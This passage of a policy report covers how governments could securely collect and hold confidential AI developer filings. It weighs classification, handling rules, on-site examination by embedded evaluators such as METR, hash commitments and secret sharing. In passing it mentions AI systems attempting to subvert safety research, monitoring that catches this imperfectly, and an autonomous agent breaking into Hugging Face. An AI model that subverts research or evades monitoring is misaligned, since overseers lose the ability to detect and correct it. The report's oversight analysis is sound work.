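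The weakness extends to the systems that matter most. Agencies are supposed to be moving to "zero trust", an approach that checks every request for access, even one from inside the network. GAO's *Information Security*, a list of open recommendations, includes four for Commerce from November 2026. One is to document the department's progress toward zero trust on its high-value assets and high-impact systems. A repository of AI filings ought to be one of these.

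Many other agencies also fall short. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, the November audit behind those recommendations, found that only five of 22 civilian agencies had followed all the zero-trust guidance it checked. Many agencies cited a lack of staff and money. FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reported that 13 had fully documented their progress on their most important systems, six had partly done so and three had not done so at all. In an earlier GAO review, officials at 21 of 23 agencies said they had not fully put in place the network security and data protection tools of a government-wide monitoring program.

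Agencies' results in annual security audits vary a good deal. The Small Business Administration fell below the federal baseline in nine of ten areas in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop. The Department of Veterans Affairs essentially failed its audit for the same year, MeriTalk reported, though the department objected that the auditors had not fully captured its current state. The Environmental Protection Agency did much better. Its inspector general (EPA OIG) rated its program at level 4 overall, so a civilian agency can meet the standard. But the auditors still found deficiencies in its data loss prevention, the type of control meant to stop someone from emailing a filing out of the agency.

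Inspectors general rated information security at 15 of 23 major agencies "not effective" in 2022, down from 18 the year before, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*. These ratings cover whole departments, and a small, isolated repository could be much safer than its department. But they are a strong reason to keep the filings off the department's ordinary network, which at Commerce probably doesn't reach ISL3.

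Gaps in quantum-resistant encryption are widespread but matter less here. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026) reported in October that none of 24 agencies had fully adopted selected practices for encryption that future quantum computers can't break. RAND lists such encryption at ISL4. Spies could copy encrypted files now and read them years later, but most AI filings would be worth little by then.

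California is improving from a low base. The average score in the Military Department's tests rose from 55 out of 100 in fiscal 2021–22 to 69 two years later, according to Cal OES. In a separate measure of policies and procedures, state agencies averaged 1.85 out of 4, just under the minimum target of 2. The state also publishes figures for 29 individual controls, including these five:

| Control | Average implementation across California state agencies |
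|---|---|
| Multi-factor login | 94% |
| Log management | 91% |
| Encryption across the organization | 71% |
| Detection of insider threats | 58% |
| Data loss prevention | 47% |

Of these five controls, the state has done best on the one that keeps outsiders from logging in and worst on the two that guard against an insider or a careless employee sending files out. Only two of the 29 controls, management of software suppliers (34%) and limits on which programs may run (41%), scored lower than data loss prevention. Agencies blamed staff shortages most, followed by budgets. Agencies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees averaged 10.5 dedicated security staff, compared with an industry recommendation of 20 to 50.

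Cal OES may do better than the average, since it is one of the four core partners in the state's cybersecurity center. The state reasonably withholds each agency's results to avoid helping attackers, but this means developers can't check how well Cal OES protects their filings.

Controls can also fail because someone in authority orders an exception. The January 2025 order that created the Department of Government Efficiency told agency heads to give its staff full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concluded that Congress and the public lack assurance that several agencies protected their data. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that the SEC and the Commerce Department's NOAA were among the agencies that gave the auditors incomplete information. A similar order would also cover unclassified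 AI filings, unless a statute said who could read them.

### Attacks are getting faster

AI has shortened the time defenders have to repair a flaw. After outages in November 2026 grounded flights and disrupted banks, Representative James Walkinshaw wrote that many appeared to result from companies and agencies rushing to fix weaknesses that AI tools were finding at record speed (Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026)). This is one congressman's account, and it concerns the discovery of flaws, not thefts. Spies can also use AI to search for flaws. Pistillo and colleagues note that the National Security Agency reportedly uses limited-release models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July worked autonomously.

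The 2024 intrusion at CISA came eleven days after flaws in the type of device involved became public. An agency that takes that long to fix its portal runs a larger risk now than it would have then.

Faster attacks also make RAND's scale harder to use, since it measures attackers in people, months and dollars. If AI agents can do much of the work of ten professionals, a criminal with an OC2 budget might carry out an OC3 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to need to revisit their assessments as capabilities advance, and the workshop took place in May 2025, when AI was far weaker. For attacks over the internet, an agency would be prudent to aim a level higher than the scale suggests. Isolation remains more effective than most other measures, because an attacker who finds a flaw in an unconnected machine still has to reach it.

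Agencies have less help from CISA, which protects civilian federal networks. Its staff has shrunk from nearly 3,400 to roughly 2,200, according to Walkinshaw, while the homeland security secretary told Congress in June that it needs 2,800. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked GAO to examine the effects of the cuts. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). They would fill less than half of the shortfall. A new AI office that required clearances could face similar delays in hiring its first examiners.

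## Should the reports be classified, and who should read them?

If the US government classified the reports, the receiving agency would have to keep them on classified networks, which come closer than the government's other systems to the protection the reports would need against a foreign state. The agency also couldn't share them with anyone who lacks a security clearance, including most AI researchers and nearly all state government employees.

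### When can the government classify a company's information?

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for most US secrets. An official with the authority to classify must find that the information meets three conditions:

- The government owns it, controls it, or produced it (or had somebody else produce it).
- It falls under one of eight headings. Two could cover AI reports: "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and vulnerabilities of systems or infrastructure that matter to national security.
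- Its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the official can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as top secret if its disclosure would cause exceptionally grave damage, secret if the damage would be serious, and confidential, the lowest level, if the damage would be less than serious.

The first condition is awkward to apply to mandated reports because the developer wrote them. An agency that holds a copy decides who reads it, so it can probably claim to control the information. But the order defines control as a power of the agency that originated the information, and a lawyer could argue that no agency originated a company's filing.

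The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so harm to a developer's market position is not enough to justify classification. In the invented filing, an official could probably classify the details of the filter that fails to block requests for hacking help, at least until the developer fixed it. Classifying the share of R&D spending that goes to compute would be much harder to justify. However, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the order's tests. A table comparing how five developers use their compute might qualify even if no single filing did.

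The developer's own copy stays unclassified whatever the agency decides. So does any copy the developer has sent to California, because states can't classify information under the order.

Unlike classified information, controlled unclassified information (CUI) doesn't require a finding that its release would damage national security. But a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit the protection, so an agency can't invent its own category. The handling clause in the FRONTIER Act would probably qualify incident reports and risk summaries as CUI. Readers need a lawful government purpose but no clearance. By default, agencies protect CUI at the moderate level, roughly two steps below the protection needed against an attack by a state.

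Mishandling CUI is not a crime in itself, but other laws punish much of the same conduct. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. Anyone who steals a trade secret for a foreign government faces up to 15 years, whether or not it is classified. Classification would therefore raise the penalties for leaking more than those for spying.

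### How the law treats other industries' secrets

Congress has often created special categories for information that companies hold or submit. The five below range from light protection to the strictest in US law.

| Category | Who may read it | Vetting | Storage | Penalty for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards information | People with a need to know at the regulator, the plants and their contractors; some state officials | Fingerprint check by the FBI and a background check | Locked containers; computers that unauthorized people can't reach over a network | Fines; up to 2 years in prison if willful, or 20 if meant to help a foreign nation |
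| Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information (program lapsed in 2023) | Trained users with a need to know | None as standard; the government could require a check | Locked containers when unattended | Civil penalties; discipline for federal staff |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Trained federal, state and local officials and contractors who protect infrastructure | None as standard | Locked or access-controlled when unattended | For federal staff, up to 1 year in prison and dismissal |
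| Confidential bank-supervision information | The regulator's staff; the bank's directors and employees, and some of its advisers | Ordinary checks for government jobs | Each regulator's own rules | Up to 10 years in prison under the law on misusing government property |
| Restricted Data (nuclear weapons and materials) | Cleared people with a need to know | Full clearance, usually from the Department of Energy | Approved safes, rooms and classified networks | Up to life in prison if meant to help a foreign nation |

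Mandated reports cannot be designated Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, because the designation covers only information that companies submit voluntarily. It might suit the parts of the White House's incident scheme that remain voluntary.

Restricted Data is the only category that would cover the developer's own copy of a report. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private physicist who has never worked for the government. A similar law for AI methods would require clearances for thousands of engineers and conflict with the field's practice of publishing much of its research. It might also fail in court. In 1979 the government won an order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other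 publications printed similar material. No higher court has decided how far such a law can bind private citizens. Congress is unlikely to pass an AI version just to protect a few dozen filings a year.

Bank supervision is the closest comparison to AI developer reporting in purpose. The regulator treats an examination report as its own property, and the bank may not publish it without permission, though the bank can still discuss the underlying facts about its business. Unauthorized disclosure can lead to prison, but that penalty did not prevent this kind of material from being compromised in the email system of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

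The rules for nuclear safeguards information are the best model for AI reports. The information stays unclassified, so a regulator can hire readers within weeks, but the rules still require vetting and isolated computers, and violators can go to prison. Governors, their designated staff and members of Congress can read it without giving fingerprints. Congress would have to create a new category for AI reports, since the existing law applies only to nuclear materials and facilities. The main weakness is the vetting, because a fingerprint check finds people with criminal records, and a foreign intelligence service would recruit someone without a record.

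### Who would need a clearance?

An investigation for a top-secret clearance covers about the last ten years of a person's life. Investigators check police, credit and tax records, interview the applicant, and talk to former colleagues and neighbors. The investigation for a secret clearance relies mostly on records. An official then weighs the results against 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and foreign influence. Afterwards, automated systems keep checking for new arrests or financial trouble. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires approval beyond a top-secret clearance.

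In 2024, the fastest 90% of security clearance cases took about eight months for top secret and four to five months for secret. An examiner who started in January and needed a top secret clearance would miss at least two rounds of quarterly filings before reading one. The investigations are relatively cheap, at a few hundred dollars for secret and several thousand for top secret.

Suppose a regulator has 12 readers, three system administrators, two lawyers and three contractors, and oversees five developers. If it classified the filings, all 20 people would need clearances. Each developer might also need four clearances, or 20 in total, so that its security chief, a lawyer and two engineers could hear the government's response. The companies themselves would need facility clearances, which involve a government review of foreign ownership and vetting of senior managers.

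The engineers could be the hardest to clear. Only US citizens can normally hold a clearance, though an agency may grant a non-citizen with rare expertise limited access up to the secret level. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the US. Many of them will not be citizens. Citizens with relatives in China can qualify, but those ties make an investigation slower and a refusal more likely. The security concern is real, because a foreign government can put pressure on an engineer's parents, but these rules would still exclude many of the people best able to judge whether an efficiency gain came from AI.

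State employees can get security clearances, but the Department of Homeland Security has to sponsor them and normally does so only up to the secret level. Cal OES probably has some cleared staff already, since state emergency offices receive terrorism warnings. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services would presumably start with few or none.

Hiring is difficult even without this hurdle. The federal center that tests AI models is a small civilian office with a budget of $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center still had no permanent leader by November.

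A regulator could get around the shortage by borrowing people who already hold clearances. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to give the technical work of testing AI models to federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure buildings and cleared specialists, and their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year, which is at least three times the testing center's whole budget, and $20 million to $50 million in each later year. A regulator that only needed help reading a few dozen reports would spend much less.

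### What would classification add?

The best argument for classifying the reports is that they would have to be kept on an isolated network. The hackers who broke into the US Treasury in 2024 did not reach its classified systems, and OPM, the SEC and the OCC all lost files from ordinary networks. The rules for classified information also leave an agency much less choice about security, so protection would not depend on an official who might rate the reports as routine paperwork. An agency could put unclassified reports on an equally isolated network of its own, but it would have to choose to build one and find the money for it.

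Vetting readers adds less security than it seems to. About four million people have clearances, and some of them have caused very large leaks. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard, held a top-secret clearance when he posted hundreds of pages of intelligence documents online in 2022 and 2023. His clearance didn't entitle him to read them, since he had no need to know, but he could open them anyway. The same failure of access control could happen just as easily with AI reports.

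But classification would make the regulator worse at its job. The regulator could no longer ask a university expert on AI oversight to spend an afternoon on a puzzling figure. An examiner in Sacramento could not compare findings with one in Washington unless both had clearances and a secure line. Sharing reports with Britain or the EU would require a formal decision to disclose American secrets to a foreign government. These problems would mostly affect work on the ordinary figures about automation, which would also do the least damage if stolen.

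Developers could still discuss their own filings, since their copies would remain unclassified, but they could not freely discuss the government's answers. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign group is exploiting a developer's filter that fails in long conversations. The regulator could tell the developer's cleared security chief, but the chief could not explain the problem to the engineer repairing the filter if that engineer was a French citizen without access to classified information. Officials can sometimes write an unclassified version, but the group can keep using the flaw while they do.

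Classification also tends to last longer than necessary. Under Order 13526, officials must choose a date or event for declassification, and the developer's repair of the flaw would be a suitable event. If they can't settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, and they may extend it to 25, far longer than most AI filings would stay sensitive.

It would be sensible to keep most reports in an unclassified category modeled on nuclear safeguards information. The regulator could classify only its own analysis that draws on intelligence and the details of the few weaknesses that would help someone build a weapon or attack the country. Few people would then need clearances, perhaps five or six at the agency and one or two at each developer.

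### The 2026 dispute over secret assessments

The federal government recently tried secrecy in AI oversight, and it spread well beyond the tests it started with. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

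Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access to the models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, this access must come with suitable requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Many reporting laws provide less protection, though the order leaves the details to a framework that officials were to design within 60 days.

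Classifying the tests makes some sense. A published test of hacking skill would show criminals which tasks a model can do for them, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The government also produces the tests itself, so the legal question about companies' documents doesn't apply.

Within about a week, officials extended the secrecy to other work. They directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian testing center, to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order, though it could continue its tests privately. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the decision. The *Journal* cited unnamed sources and officials' growing fear that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Five months later, ABC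 News found that the center had still not resumed publishing and that, according to former officials, its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials to object to the pause. Budd (2026) pointed out that the center had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. These reports contained no American developer's secrets, so the need to protect confidential filings does not easily explain a pause that covered them too. However, a detailed account of a flaw can help attackers, whoever built the model.

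The framework was ready by August 1, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that Order 14409 classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models but does not say the framework is classified. An official told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Selected companies saw the text at a meeting on August 4.

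Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the contents, including that models would be kept in high-security environments during the review period, with detailed logs of who used them and limited access for employees. These handling rules are sensible, and publishing them in general terms would reveal little. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the definition of a covered model relied on terms like "state-of-the-art" that nobody had clearly defined. Smaller developers that had not been at the meeting could only guess whether it applied to them.

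Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to release the framework "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan's newsletter that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency that people can question. In September, more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Their letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned of a loss of public trust.

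The FAS proposal raises the more practical objection that developers can't examine classified tests or check that the government applies them equally to every company. A developer that can't tell whether it is being treated fairly may stay out of a voluntary scheme.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under FOIA, the federal public-records law, to obtain the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which includes the seven-page framework. The government withheld the framework partly under FOIA's exemption for classified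 information. Either the official who spoke to Axios in August was not referring to the framework, or the government classified it later. Order 13526 allows the government to classify a document even after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions.

Another 28 records are messages to AI developers about which partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government cited the same national security reason and the exemption for confidential business information, and said the partners' names came from customer lists submitted in confidence. This may be the closest precedent for classifying a developer's filing, though a court could still reject the claim.

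Critics of the framework were mostly asking to see the rules, not companies' secrets. In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, drew a comparison with banking and said that outside auditors need to know how the regulator defines a violation. Bank regulators publish their rules and keep their examination reports confidential. An AI regulator could likewise publish its questions, definitions and general statistics while keeping developers' answers confidential. The events of 2026 suggest that a statute should require this explicitly, because an agency left to choose may keep everything secret.

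### Workable handling rules

An agency protects a report mostly through everyday rules about who may open it and what they may do with it. The rules below would work for unclassified reports and, with clearances added, for classified ones.

Every field of a filing should carry its own marking. In the invented filing, the regulator could mark the share of research that AI leads as suitable for publication after a year, the compute figures as restricted, and the failing filter as highly restricted. Developers would propose the markings and an examiner would check them. With 40 filings a year of eight fields each, that is 320 markings, or about 27 hours of work at five minutes each. Arguing with developers would take more time, because they have an incentive to mark too much as sensitive.

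A need-to-know rule restricts access only if the agency names who may read each line of a filing. If all 12 readers can open all eight lines, there are 96 combinations of reader and line. Suppose instead that three security examiners read only the two lines on subversion attempts and the filter, five analysts read the five lines of figures, three planners read the launch date, and one director reads everything. That leaves 42 combinations, and only four people can give away how to beat the filter. But only the director would notice that monitoring failures rose in the same quarter as automation. Good regulation depends on noticing such connections, so the director needs enough time to read the filings properly.

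Reviewing the access logs for an hour each week would take about 52 hours a year. A developer could also get a count of the people who had opened its filing. The logs would then be sensitive themselves, because a sudden increase in reading would reveal to a company, or to an intruder, that the government was investigating that company.

Copying rules should forbid downloads and allow printed pages only if each has a number and a return date. This will slow analysts down, and some will work from memory and make mistakes. Other agencies should read the reports in the regulator's system unless they have shown that they can protect a copy equally well. This rule would matter most for the state attorneys general who could opt in under the FRONTIER Act. An attorney general investigating a fatal accident would reasonably resent having to travel to Washington, so the rule needs an emergency exception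 that can be granted quickly.

Members of Congress don't need clearances to read classified information, but their staff do. A fair rule would let members of the relevant committees, and two named staff from each party, read filings in a secure room. Elected politicians are hard to punish for leaks, but without their access nobody outside the executive branch could check whether the regulator was ignoring the reports. State legislators have no equivalent right to classified information, which is another reason to keep most filings unclassified.

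A judge in a dispute over a fine should be able to read the full filing on paper, because hackers have already stolen sealed files from the courts' electronic system. Using paper slows a case down, but classification would do more harm. In civil cases the government can claim that evidence is a state secret, and a developer might then be unable to see the evidence against it.

The regulator should set a deletion date for each field when the report arrives. It could delete details of a weakness 90 days after the repair and most other text after two years, keeping a few figures to show trends. Federal agencies may destroy records only on schedules that the National Archives has approved, so the regulator would need approval for the dates in advance. It would also have to suspend deletion during lawsuits. Deleting reports may leave an investigator in 2030 unable to prove that a company misled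 the government in 2027. Requiring developers to keep their originals for longer would help, though a dishonest company could alter them.

The agency should notify developers within 72 hours of when it reasonably believes their reports have been breached, the same deadline developers would face under the FRONTIER Act. Some warnings will be false alarms, and an early warning can alert an intruder whom investigators are still watching, as OPM's investigators were in 2014. A senior official could give written approval for a short delay. But if the stolen files might describe an unrepaired weakness, the developer's need to fix it should usually come first.

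Finally, officials still know what they read after they leave government. Federal ethics law stops former officials from lobbying on certain matters they handled, but it generally lets them take a job at the company they regulated. The rule for senior bank examiners is stricter. For a year after leaving, they can't work for a bank they recently examined. For AI reports, the ban should cover every frontier developer, because an examiner's knowledge of one company's plans is most useful to its competitors. A one-year ban is long enough for most of the figures in the reports to go out of date.

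Such a ban would make it even harder to hire AI specialists, who can earn far more in industry. The government could keep paying examiners during the year after they leave. If two examiners earning $180,000 each left every year, this would cost $360,000 a year, which is small compared with the value of what they know.

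## Can regulators get the information without storing it all?

After the EDGAR intrusion, the SEC reduced how much sensitive information it would hold. Mutual funds were due to start sending it a full list of their holdings every month. In 2019 the SEC told them to compile the lists monthly but file them quarterly, and to show them to officials sooner on request. This left less for thieves to steal, but the SEC received the information later. In 2024 it voted to require monthly filing because it wanted fresher data, and in 2025 it postponed the change.

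An AI regulator has more options than the SEC used. It could ask for less information, read records at the developer's offices, or use cryptography to limit what its own copy reveals.

### Asking for less

The easiest change is to ask for numbers and tick boxes instead of explanations. A developer would report only the number and severity of attempts by AI systems to subvert research, not how its monitoring caught them. But the regulator would miss the most important part of the record that Chan and colleagues propose, an assessment of whether the AI was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood its instructions. Without that assessment, a regulator who learned of three attempts could not tell whether they were minor misunderstandings or deliberate subversion that might justify stopping the work.

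Reporting in bands would hide exact figures. If developers reported the share of research that AI leads only as 0–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or 75–100%, a thief would learn roughly how far automation had gone. The regulator would see a rise from 24% to 26% but miss one from 26% to 49%. Requiring developers to tick a box whenever the share moved by more than five points in a quarter would restore most of the regulator's warning of such changes. A thief who saw that a company had just moved from one band to the next could also infer that its share was probably still close to the boundary.

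A regulator can also leave out the technical details and track each problem by a code. Since 2020, brokers reporting to the SEC's database of stock trades have first turned each customer's Social Security number into a code, so officials can follow one investor's trades across several brokers without storing the number. Similarly, a developer could report that "flaw 17" is serious and that it expects to fix it in six weeks. Someone who stole that report wouldn't learn how to exploit the flaw, but the regulator couldn't judge whether it was serious or warn other developers who might have the same one.

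Early deletion limits how much a thief can take at once. Five developers that each filed eight times a year would send 360 filings over the nine years of ARI's proposed regime. An agency that deleted each filing after a year would never hold more than about 40. But deletion would not have stopped the EDGAR thieves, who copied filings as they arrived.

Deletion also makes it harder to correct mistakes that come to light late. US law requires the FBI to destroy its records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours of the background check. Before that rule took effect, GAO looked at six months in which the FBI had kept the records longer and used them to start 235 attempts to recover guns from people it should not have approved. Next-day deletion would have prevented 228 of these attempts. An AI regulator that deleted developers' reports could also lose evidence it later needed.

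### Reading the records where they are

Under ARI's blueprint, developers would always have to keep internal records, and an examiner could ask to see them if a filing raised questions. The regulator could send its own staff or hire an accredited outside firm, which would get secure access to the records. Developers would face penalties for failing to keep the records or knowingly making false statements, but not for correcting an error in good faith. A separate team would continuously examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks.

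ARI proposes this in addition to quarterly filings. A legislature could go further by cutting the filings to a few figures and having examiners read everything else at the developer's offices, on the developer's machines, and take away only their conclusions. A thief who broke into the agency would then find little more than those figures and conclusions. The records would be no easier to steal than before, since the developer already had them.

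The agency would need more people, because reading on site takes longer than opening a file. Placing two resident examiners at each of five developers would cost $1.8 million a year in salaries, at $180,000 per examiner. Each examiner would also need an account or a desk inside the company, which would give attackers another way in. At OPM, for example, an intruder logged in with a contractor's account.

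Examiners who work inside a company can still miss important information. In early 2012 the OCC had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase while one of the bank's trading portfolios grew enormously. The bank left information about the portfolio out of some of its regular reports, and the examiners did not notice. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion. Examiners who rely on a company's files have to know what to ask for, whereas a regulator with its own archive can at least check for missing reports.

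### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have started to let outsiders read their records on site, though so far the outsiders have been private organizations and the developers have kept the right to withhold some things. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), from a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's terms. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, a place to work, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. It encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

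Anthropic decided in advance not to share a few kinds of information with evaluators, including customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of its models. It reasoned that evaluators, like bank examiners, also work with other companies, and that a leaked design would do a lot of harm, while design details usually add little to a risk assessment. Staff can still share especially relevant design details with internal approval. A government that collected unredacted reports would also have to decide what to exclude, and Anthropic's reasoning is persuasive for most purposes.

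Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents its arrangement with the evaluator METR as a substitute for publishing everything, since some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's permission and may state what access it actually got. Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

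OpenAI used to have tighter control over what outside evaluators published. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up (METR, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

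Some evidence suggests that reading the private records changes an evaluator's mind. METR read the full version of Anthropic's August risk report, which included real examples of worrying behavior by its models and how the monitoring had reacted. 春夏冬 reports that METR then rated two ways AI could sabotage safety research as riskier, and the monitoring as weaker, than the public version suggested. METR probably would not have learned this from a form with numbers and tick boxes. The review took place under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, but Anthropic did neither.

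In a separate assessment, METR used records and interviews between August 12 and October 29 to examine how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Brinsa, one of its most useful facts was the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic employees. A regulator could ask for that date on a form. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A public regulator could do the same, so that legislators would know what they were taking on trust.

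In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last point is right, and it is the main difference between METR and a bank examiner, whom the bank can't remove. The claim about independence is harder to judge, because METR discloses the social ties but has also publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. A statute that gave government examiners the access METR has would fix the problem of authority. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

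Examiners are targets too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house. A spy who wanted information about all four might have found METR easier to break into than any of them. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by accident, but failed. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

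Anthropic addresses this risk by separating the six from everyone else at METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. That limits how far a secret can spread, but it also stops METR from using what the six learn to compare Anthropic with other developers. A regulator with a separate team at each company would have the same problem. It could have each team write its conclusions in the same format and let a few senior officials compare them, but the comparison would depend on the quality of the teams' methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports.

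### Filing a fingerprint instead of the document

If the records stay with the developer, a dishonest company can rewrite them before an examiner asks for them. A hash commitment guards against this by using a hash function, a public formula that turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two documents that give the same string.

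1. The developer finishes its quarterly record and generates a long random number.
2. It joins the two and runs them through the hash function, which gives a fingerprint of, say, 64 characters.
3. It sends the fingerprint to the agency, which stores it with the date.
4. The developer keeps the record and the random number.
5. If the agency later demands the record, the developer hands over both. The agency runs them through the same function and checks that the result matches the stored fingerprint.

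The random number protects records that are easy to guess. If a record contained only a whole percentage, a thief could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible values and see which one matched. With a long random number mixed in, there are far too many combinations to try.

A thief who stole a whole archive of fingerprints would learn almost nothing, except perhaps from the dates. An extra fingerprint in the middle of a quarter suggests that something important happened.

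The fingerprint proves that the developer has not changed the record since the filing date. It doesn't prove that the record was true or complete, so a company that wrote down 20% when the real figure was 40% would pass the check. A developer could also file the fingerprints of two versions, one honest and one flattering, and later open whichever suited it, so the agency should accept only one fingerprint for each report. And a company that would rather be fined than reveal a record can claim to have lost it, so the penalty for losing a record has to be at least as high as the penalty for whatever the record might show.

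Estonia has used linked fingerprints since 2012 to detect tampering in several state registers, including health and court records. The Estonian government holds these documents itself, so the example shows that fingerprints can work on a large scale, but not how companies behave when they keep the originals.

The main drawback of fingerprints is that the regulator can't read them, so it can't tell which records to request. They work best alongside a few figures that the agency can read. Fingerprints also make early deletion safer. An agency could delete a report's text after two years and keep its fingerprint for ten. If an investigator needed the report in 2033, the developer would have to produce the original, and the agency could check it against the fingerprint to detect any change.

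### Computing a total without seeing the parts

Sometimes a regulator only needs to know about the industry as a whole. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect confidential figures as industry-wide aggregates, and ARI wants the government to publish an aggregate report every year. Normally, whoever adds up the figures has to see each company's. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting each figure into random parts and giving each part to a different body.

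Suppose three developers want to report how many thousands of chips they use for AI agents that do research. The true figures are 120, 310 and 205. Everyone agrees to keep only the last three digits of any sum. Developer A, whose figure is 120, picks two numbers at random, 742 and 519, and then chooses 859 as the third so that the three add up to 2,120, which ends in 120. It sends a different one of these numbers to each of three bodies. The other developers do the same with their own figures.

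| | First body | Second body | Third body | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 742 | 519 | 859 | 120 |
| Developer B | 88 | 634 | 588 | 310 |
| Developer C | 967 | 341 | 897 | 205 |
| Last three digits of the column's sum | 797 | 494 | 344 | 635 |

Each body adds up its own column and announces the result. The three results add up to 1,635, and the last three digits give the total, 635,000 chips. The method works for any total below 1,000, and larger totals only need more digits. Only the developer has seen its own true figure. Even if the first two bodies pooled their numbers for Developer A, every figure from 0 to 999 would still be possible.

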